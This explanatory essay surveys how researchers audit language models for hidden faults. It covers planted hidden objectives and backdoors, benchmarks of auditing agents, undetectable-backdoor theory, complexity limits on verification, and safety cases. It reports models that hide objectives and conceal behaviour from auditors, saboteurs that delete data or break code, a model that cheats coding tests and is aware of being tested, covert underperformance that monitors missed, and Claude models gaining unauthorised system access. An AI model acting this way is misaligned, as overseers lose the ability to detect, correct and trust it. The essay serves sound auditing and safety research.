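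In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested tools that don't need images containing the cue. They planted 12 triggers in a classifier with 1,000 classes. For example, a smiley face made it label an image "bullfrog", and a fork could make it label one "cicada". Nine tools then produced pictures of features that would push the classifier towards the wrong label. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. Everyone had to choose each trigger from a list of eight options.

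Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool got people above 50% on average. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that only 43% of people had recognised it. The group with all nine tools did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool helped much with triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as a jaguar pattern.

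This task was much easier than a real audit. People knew that a trigger existed, the tools already targeted the wrong answer, and the correct option was on the list. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

### A hidden objective in a language model

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which applied this kind of test to a language model. The company's researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

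Three out of four is encouraging, but it is little evidence of which tools were responsible. A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, and expert teams are hard to recruit. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one such agent, which could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and its tests confirmed this.

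The investigator solved the game in 13% of runs. It often got stuck on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent and the agent could always recognise a correct answer, four runs would have been enough to reach that rate, since 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%. So probably the investigators tended to make the same mistakes, or the agent combining their findings couldn't always tell which finding was right.

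Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can help people find a fault they don't know about. But some of the success may come from text search, as Nanda and colleagues had warned. Outside auditors often can't see a model's training data, and searching it wouldn't reveal a fault that arose without any suspicious document. Anthropic also developed its investigator on the same game it used for testing, so the investigator may succeed less often on other models.

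### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

A test with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in a particular setting. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

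Each behaviour appears in four models. The researchers planted it by training on either conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour or invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and it usually had one extra tool. None of the tools searched the training data. After each investigation, Claude listed ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They did this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

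Three of the black-box tools take the model out of its usual role by having it continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply whose first words the investigator has chosen. In some runs, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for these tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| The user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
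| Chosen first words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Whether the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. The tools made almost no difference when the researchers had used conversations instead of documents, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points when the researchers had used the stronger training against confession.

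With chat alone, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features, it found the bias in 8 of 16, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about particular laws. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. When a black-box tool had that model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, which led the investigator to the answer in 15 of 16 runs.

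Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools separately on whether their output contained evidence of the behaviour. Some tools did well on this but didn't help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. This was partly because the investigator often ignored its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text without a helper, it never did. At other times a tool misled it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following this up.

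The investigator also had trouble forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

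A more capable investigator would probably make better use of such hints, so the gap may narrow. But the success rates overstate how well a real audit would go, because an auditor who makes ten guesses still has to work out which one is right. The investigator also knew that every model had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would report a fault in a harmless model.

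### An audit with harmless models in it

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could tell saboteurs from harmless models. They made five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of Anthropic and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

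The auditor classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. The auditor put the chance of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of them. This resembles the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench, although here all the evidence was in the models' behaviour.

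Anthropic had reported a similar result with an earlier agent, which brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to pick them out from many worrying conversations.

Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The test therefore shows that a behavioural audit can catch a model that makes little effort to hide. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits missed a more narrowly planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it favoured. Auditors most need evidence from inside the model in cases like that, but AuditBench gives little reason to expect it from current white-box tools, which did worst on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

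### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models that nobody had tampered with. Their program collected 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag anything unexpected. An agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find what caused the behaviour.

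In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The agent had found, without looking inside the model, that the original names caused the mistake. Investigations like this cost about a dollar or two each, and the program has produced thousands of them.

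The researchers then tested whether white-box tools could help explain such behaviour. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with two target models, two other predictors (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and prompts and settings that Claude Fable 5 had spent a night improving. A weak investigator therefore can't be the only reason that white-box tools have disappointed. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious motive for finding this.

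Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these tools have done better on planted faults because narrow training tends to leave a concept in the activations that has nothing to do with the prompt, so an auditor only has to notice that it doesn't belong. But in Gemma's case, the cause was a pair of names already in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

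The test covers behaviour that someone has already noticed, so it does not measure whether auditors can discover a fault. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment itself. This ruled out steering, the method behind the best-known result on an unplanted fault.

Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour, including one in which Anthropic traced replies in Russian to malformed training data. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The investigators could perhaps have reached the same idea without the tool, though it may still have saved them time.

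### Test awareness in released models

The best-known result is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which misaligned behaviour reappeared once researchers subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test". They must already have suspected that test awareness mattered, because they built the vector to represent it. The experiment confirmed that suspicion and measured the effect of test awareness, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault has no concept to start from.

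Anthropic has continued to use white-box tools in this way. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system cards (safety reports that accompany a release) for Sonnet 4.5 and, in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 describe using them to investigate questions such as whether a model suspects a test without writing this down, thinks about how a grader will judge it, or has negative emotions that it doesn't express. Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, and most of the examples come with a warning about how far to trust the tools. The examples are evidence that white-box tools can raise concerns that a model's text does not, but they can't show how many concerns the tools have missed.

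Written reasoning can also reveal test awareness. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's evaluations. But the news site Transformer reports that Astra mentioned much more often in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, even though it writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models. The true rate of test awareness may therefore be higher than its written reasoning suggests, and some of the improvement could come from Astra recognising the tests. For the same reason, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had doubts about how much its own tests of Astra could show.

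OpenAI wants auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning, partly because that method may become less reliable. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this.

### What planted faults can stand for

Planted faults allow a fair comparison of tools, because every tool faces the same fault and the researchers know the answer. They can also show that a method fails under easy conditions. Using them to estimate how many natural faults an audit would miss is much harder, because the result depends heavily on how researchers plant the faults. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% with the training method that made behaviours easiest to find and 22.2% with the one that made them hardest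 to find, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the rate for natural faults, or whether that rate lies between them.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found the same strong dependence on training in another set of test models, called model organisms. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

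Planting a fault can also damage a model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published test models that follow a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The training had lowered the quality of their conversation to about 86% of the original model's and made their reasoning look different. The researchers planted the same rules again with a gentler method that preserved more of the model's abilities. One white-box tool improved most at recovering the rule where those abilities improved most.

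Planting a fault can damage a model and make a tool look worse than it would on an undamaged one, but the foreign concepts left by narrow training can make the tool look better. A developer can't correct a benchmark's miss rate without knowing which effect is larger.

Wang and colleagues then built test models closer to a real medical chatbot. They planted biases such as giving low doses to Asian patients or choosing aggressive treatment for young patients. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models, starting with ten answers that showed the bias. It found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering the models towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias. Without white-box tools, the auditor did best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. A model that picked up such a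 bias from medical texts, rather than having it planted, might well never mention it.

Some planted faults are also too weak to be a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 AuditBench models showed their documented behaviour. Only 7 showed it on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The paper's new auditing method worked on all 7, but the check had removed the models with the faintest behaviour. Auditors can't select natural faults this way, and a dose error that affects one patient in a thousand would fail the check by a wide margin.

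Searching for a planted fault differs from searching for a natural one, even when the planted fault is perfectly realistic. Most of these experiments have one fault to find, and the search ends once someone finds it. A real model may have no serious faults or twenty, so an auditor who has found one still has to decide whether to keep looking. The scoring can also penalise good work. The models in AuditBench kept any faults they had before others were planted, and an investigator that reported only one of the original faults would have failed.

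## Whether a complete search is computationally possible

An auditor who has found one fault can't tell whether others remain without searching everything the model could do. People who disagree about guarantees also disagree about whether the obstacles to such a search are practical or mathematical. Better methods and faster computers could remove practical obstacles, but not mathematical ones.

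The most obvious search is to run the model on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 pieces, the length of a short paragraph. If every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰) had been a computer checking a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 10¹¹⁶ prompts, or one in every 10³⁵⁴. A complete search therefore has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once, as the compact proofs did on a small scale for the task of picking the largest number.

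### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people think that mathematics has already settled whether a complete search is possible. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues, from theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. A question about programs is undecidable if no single method can answer it correctly for every program. Turing showed that whether a program will ever stop is undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to every yes-or-no question about what a program computes, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

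A chatbot could be built to run a long calculation and recommend a fatal dose if the calculation ever finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a chatbot will ever recommend a fatal dose could therefore also tell whether any calculation will finish, which Turing showed to be impossible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Turing's result to AI systems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They conclude that no program can determine, for every AI system, whether it will always satisfy a given requirement.

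The theorem is about arbitrary models, so it doesn't rule out a tool that is right about one particular model, or about every model of a restricted kind. It also allows a conservative tool that sometimes returns "not sure", which can still support a guarantee because a guarantee permits some false alarms.

A language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input is much simpler than an arbitrary program. It performs a fixed number of operations for each word-piece and then stops. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and someone with unlimited time could try them all, so Rice's theorem does not apply to a single network of this kind. Melo and colleagues therefore class this case as decidable but intractable, meaning that a method exists but would take far too long. A prompt of 100 word-pieces has about 1,561 bits, which gives 2¹⁵⁶¹ possible prompts, or about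 10⁴⁷⁰, the same number as before.

### Agents with tools and lasting memory

An agent is closer to an arbitrary program because it runs a model in a loop and can save notes for later steps. Even if the model always finishes each step, the loop may never end. If the agent's memory can grow without limit, Rice's theorem applies, and no general method can tell what such agents will eventually do.

One objection is that every real computer has limited memory, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle someone could follow it through all its states. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer this way would take a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. This reply isn't entirely convincing, because the larger computer might only have to run a short program that people had already verified. Their point about the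 number of states is stronger. A million bits of memory (about 125 kilobytes) has 2^1,000,000 possible states, whereas Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as an example of a manageable number.

They recommend building systems so that these questions have answers. The simplest way is to count an agent's steps and stop it at a fixed limit. They also propose a reward that falls the longer the system runs, until nothing it could achieve would be worth the delay. The step counter is safer because the reward helps only if training has made the system pursue it, and an inspection is supposed to establish, among other things, whether it has.

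A limit on steps makes the agent's behaviour decidable, but it doesn't make the behaviour safe or the search short. An agent limited to 1,000 word-pieces can still write any of 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to filter the outputs. A second program checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. For example, the filter could calculate the maximum dose for a patient's weight and replace any higher dose with advice to ask a pharmacist. As long as the agent and the filter always finish, no rejected output can reach the patient, and nobody has to understand the network.

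This guarantee is only as reliable as the filter's rules, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining them is the main difficulty. They also suggest starting with components proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety, but they don't build such a system.

### Why checking a network is hard

Even when a question is decidable, there may be no fast way to answer it. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a belief usually written P ≠ NP.

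Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, is NP-complete. Verifying a property here means checking whether any input in a permitted range leads to an output in a forbidden range. Each neuron in these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

The proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron and a little arithmetic can test this condition:

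1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 in every other case. A network can test every condition like this and add up the results. With 50 conditions, the output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify any such network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle.

Ruling out all failures may be even harder. Anyone can quickly confirm a failure by running the network on the input that causes it, but no single input can confirm that a network never fails. Some safe networks probably have no reasonably short proof of their safety, because if they all did, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, contrary to a widely held belief.

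### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

These results concern the hardest networks, and the networks in the proof were never trained. Katz and colleagues also showed what is achievable in practice by studying 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from an early version of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once it is known which ReLUs are on and which are off, the rest of the problem is easy, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰ possible on-off combinations.

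The method avoids most of these combinations. It starts from a trial solution in which some neurons' inputs and outputs don't match, repairs the mismatches one at a time, and guesses whether a ReLU is on or off only when repairs aren't enough. Many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter. Katz and colleagues proved several properties, including that a network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

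So NP-completeness doesn't rule out verifying a useful network. But the aircraft networks take only a few measurements as input, such as distance and speed, and their requirements are simple inequalities. A large language model can have millions of neurons, its inputs are text, and few of its requirements have an exact mathematical form.

General ability may also make a model harder to verify. Suppose a language model can reliably check proposed solutions to logic puzzles, and a prompt begins with a difficult puzzle. To find out whether any continuation of the prompt would make the model reply "correct", a verifier would have to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. This difficulty comes from a useful skill, so training the model to be more capable would not remove it.

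### Searching for circuits

Researchers might look for the parts of a model that produce its outputs, called circuits, instead of checking the outputs themselves. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how computationally hard many such searches are in plain stacks of neuron layers, which transformers also contain. They distinguished circuits that must match the network on a known input from those that must match it on every possible input.

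| Task | For a known input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Believed harder than NP-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |

The first task is harder when the circuit must work on every input, because even a proposed circuit is hard to check. A researcher can check it on a known input by running it once and comparing its output with the network's. Checking it on every input brings back the original problem of searching all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that match a model on test data often fail to match it on other inputs.

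Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much. For the first two tasks, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest answer, and fast methods that can come within any chosen percentage of it. They also ruled out several kinds of fast method that are right with high probability. These results depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The tasks aren't easier in general for shallow networks either.

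The last task in the table is much easier. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, and a researcher removes them in a fixed order until none remain. The output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so removing one of the neurons must break it at some step. The researcher can find such a neuron in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the range of possible steps. The circuit just before that step works and needs that neuron, but it may contain hundreds of others that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods are good at finding circuits of this kind, which would explain why the results are often useful but seldom as small or as faithful as researchers hoped.

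Trained networks might have a structure that makes the harder searches easy. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but say the evidence so far is against it. They still want the research to continue, but on questions that can be answered. For a guarantee, the difficulty of finding small circuits matters less than the difficulty of covering every input, because a developer could accept a large, messy explanation if it ruled out every failure.

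### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Proving that a problem is NP-complete shows that it is hard if P ≠ NP, but not how hard. For a more precise estimate, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables, with each added variable multiplying the time by at least some fixed factor.

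In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that ETH is false by giving a method whose average factor per variable falls towards 1 as the puzzles grow. A computer has checked the proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model. Claims that relied on ETH to show that a verification task must take exponential time have therefore lost that support, though they may still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out.

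The NP-completeness results are still valid because they never depended on ETH. The new method's running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables, so P ≠ NP could still be true. The finding about shallow networks is now less certain because it relies on a separate assumption that some problems stay hard even when one part of them is small. Nobody has refuted that assumption, but ETH had been a major reason to believe it and no longer supports it.

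The refutation also doesn't help anyone verify a model today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method is just an exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions). That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no puzzle that fits in a computer's memory would benefit. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use to solve such puzzles.

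The episode is a good reason to treat unproved limits with caution. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists two other widely believed assumptions about hardness that AI refuted at about the same time, although the improvements were tiny. One problem thought to need about n² steps needs at most about n^1.9992. The post suggests replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis, under which 3-SAT would still take far too long. P ≠ NP is also unproved, but it is better supported than these assumptions were, since a fast method for 3-SAT would also solve every other problem in NP quickly.

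### Faults that nobody can detect, and how to remove them

Worst-case results allow for hard cases being rare, but a person can create one on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect some planted faults. This rules out an efficient tool that finds every fault in every model, including models from untrusted sources. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such faults.

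A developer may be able to remove a fault without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to do this when the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. Suppose the right dose of a drug is exactly proportional to the patient's weight, and a model gives the wrong dose at 70 kilograms and at an unknown 1% of lower weights. The developer can split 70 at random, perhaps into 23 and 47, ask the model for the dose at each weight, and add the two. The chance that either dose is wrong is at most 2%. If the developer uses five random splits and takes the most common total, the result will be wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts.

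This kind of defence works without access to the model's internals, even when the fault is undetectable. But the developer must know that the correct answers follow the pattern, and the model must already be right most of the time. The answers to most questions people ask a chatbot have no such pattern. The defence can make a model safer, but the developer never learns what the fault was.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied when a defender can detect a planted fault as someone triggers it. In their setting, an attacker changes a program's behaviour on one special input while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender sees the changed program and an input, and must decide whether the input is the special one. Defence is possible only because the attacker's method has to work for an input chosen at random.

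Even then, the result depends on the kind of program. If a computer can efficiently learn a class of programs from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. One also exists for decision trees of moderate size, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. This defence is a simple transparency tool with a mathematical guarantee. The defender follows an input through the tree and raises the alarm if it ends at an answer that very few other inputs reach. An ordinary input seldom does this, but the special input almost always will if the change affects few enough inputs.

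Christiano and colleagues showed, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works in every case for general programs of moderate size. A large language model looks more like a general program than a decision tree. Training might still produce only models that a defender could protect, but nobody has proved that it does.

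## What a developer would have to show to rely on the tools

No efficient tool can find every fault in every model, but a developer only has to make the case for one model. Engineers in other risky industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this medical chatbot will not recommend a dangerous dose to a patient in this hospital". The engineers break that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. If a smaller claim fails, so does the main claim, unless another argument supports it.

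A developer who wanted to rest a safety case on transparency tools would need:

1. a written list of unacceptable behaviours
2. an account of the model's internals, with a limit on what the unexplained part can do
3. evidence that the account holds on unfamiliar inputs
4. a search that reaches rare triggers and has a known miss rate
5. new checks whenever the model changes

### The list of unacceptable behaviours

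Without a list of what counts as a failure, nobody can tell whether the tools missed one. One sign of a good list is that two people using it separately mark the same transcripts as failures. Outsiders should also check the list for gaps, because the developer's staff are likely to overlook the same failures in testing that they left off the list.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how difficult it is to establish that a list of threats is complete. Its chapter on misalignment covers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic then has to argue separately that these eight are enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that they are in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A developer's success against eight threats it prepared for is weak evidence about a ninth it never considered.

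Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's written principles for Claude). Anthropic notes that this understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". A model can therefore be misaligned even if everything it writes looks fine. This definition is sensible, but nobody can yet check directly whether a given computation meets it. It also leaves out honest mistakes, so a developer worried about wrong doses would have to add them.

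### An account with a bounded remainder

A developer can tolerate an unexplained part of the network if a proof derived from the network's weights, like those by Gross and colleagues, shows that this part can never turn a safe answer into a dangerous one. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

Barez and colleagues warn that examining only some of a model's parts can give developers false confidence. In one of their hypothetical examples, a team retrains a model to make it safer, then analyses the 1,000 dictionary features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that contribute to deception and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless-sounding labels can also contribute to deception, and the team didn't examine those.

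A team that inspects 1,000 features from a dictionary of 30 million has looked at one in 30,000. How the team chose them matters more than the number. If its selection includes a dangerous feature 80% of the time, and the team recognises the danger half the time, the inspection has a 40% chance of finding it. If the team initially put the chance that such a feature exists at 10%, finding nothing would lower that only to about 6%. To say that the model is safer than before, the team would also have to find something in the old version that is missing from the new one.

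A dictionary also approximates only part of the model, so a deception circuit could exist in the model but be missing from the dictionary, as Barez and colleagues point out.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what share of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, which tools they used and what those tools can't do. The conclusion should be just as specific. For example, a team could write that it found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. Attribution scores estimate how much each part affects the output. They also want independent evidence from behavioural tests, adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification.

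Developers are more honest when they state how much of a model they examined, but readers still can't use that figure to calculate the share of faults that were missed. If faults tend to be in the parts that are hardest to examine, a team that has examined 90% of a model may have much less than a 90% chance of finding any given fault.

### Unfamiliar inputs

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with cars to explain why good test results may not carry over to new inputs. American regulators test cars mainly in crashes at 35 miles an hour. Physics gives them reason to expect that a car that protects its passengers at that speed will also protect them in slower crashes, but nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks.

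Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a test for a talking toy in which all the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy could pass by refusing every request with that word and still give dangerous instructions to a child who doesn't use it.

A transparency tool could supply the missing theory by showing which rule the toy model follows. To test that explanation, the developer would write down what it predicts for new kinds of input, and someone else would choose the inputs. Gao and colleagues did part of this when they used a circuit to predict bracket-counting errors. More tests on the original kind of input would add little, because a model following the wrong rule passes those too.

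A tool can also stop working after the developer has tested it. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector doesn't raise an error when it stops working. A monitor may also miss dangerous activations if its features stop tracking the right concept. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring the tools' performance on live data and switching to cautious responses when a tool fails. A developer could measure a monitor's performance by regularly adding known bad examples, in new wordings and languages, to the text it checks.

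### A search with a known miss rate

To test whether a search reaches rare triggers, a developer could ask outsiders to plant faults and keep the triggers secret. If a tool catches each fault independently with probability c, it catches all n faults with probability cⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, a tool with a catch rate of 95% or lower would have less than a 5% chance of catching 59 out of 59. Catching all 59 therefore supports a catch rate above 95%, with 95% confidence.

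| Catch rate to establish (95% confidence) | Planted faults needed with no misses | Planted faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A developer could not establish a 99.9% catch rate by planting 3,000 copies of one fault with different trigger words, because a tool that found one copy would probably find most of the others. Even finding all 14 of the behaviours in AuditBench would establish only that a tool's catch rate is above about 81%.

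The result also applies only to faults like those planted. Strictly, the 59 planted faults have to be a random sample of the faults the claim covers. Researchers can sample from the faults a particular training method produces, but not from all the faults that might arise by accident. The developer would need a separate argument that accidental faults are no harder to find than planted ones.

A search can miss a fault because it leaves out the material that contains it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on a search by AI agents, which overlooked some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic identified those transcripts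 in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four supports only a catch rate above 47%, even if the incidents were independent. They probably weren't, because the same outside partner had built all four tests. The findings were also easier to confirm than they would have been in a search of activations, because people can read transcripts directly.

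### How "we looked and found nothing" enters a safety case

A clean inspection is evidence only about faults that the inspection could have found. Suppose models trained in a certain way have an average of two faults of a given kind, and a tool has a 95% chance of catching each one. After a clean inspection, the expected number of remaining faults is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. If faults arise independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that at least one remains is about 10%. If the tool had only a 50% chance of catching each fault, that chance would be about 63%.

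The developer therefore needs to know the tool's miss rate and how common the faults were to begin with. Experiments with planted faults can't measure how common real faults are, because the researchers decide how many to plant. Past audits of similar models might give a rough estimate, but they would have missed some faults too.

A developer could state the evidence like this: "We used this tool to inspect these parts of version 3. In earlier tests, it caught all 59 planted dosing faults that were triggered by unusual units. It found no such fault in version 3." That would support one small claim in the safety case. Other kinds of fault would need their own evidence, which a general statement such as "we found nothing dangerous" would not provide.

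### Checks after every change

In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers report completely removing a deceptive circuit, but a backup pathway has since emerged. After changing the model, a developer should repeat both the inspection and the tests with planted faults, because training may have made the tool less accurate. This could mean planting thousands of faults for every update, unless the developer can show that certain small changes don't affect the miss rate. If training rewarded the model for clean readings, the developer would also need evidence that doesn't come from the same tool.

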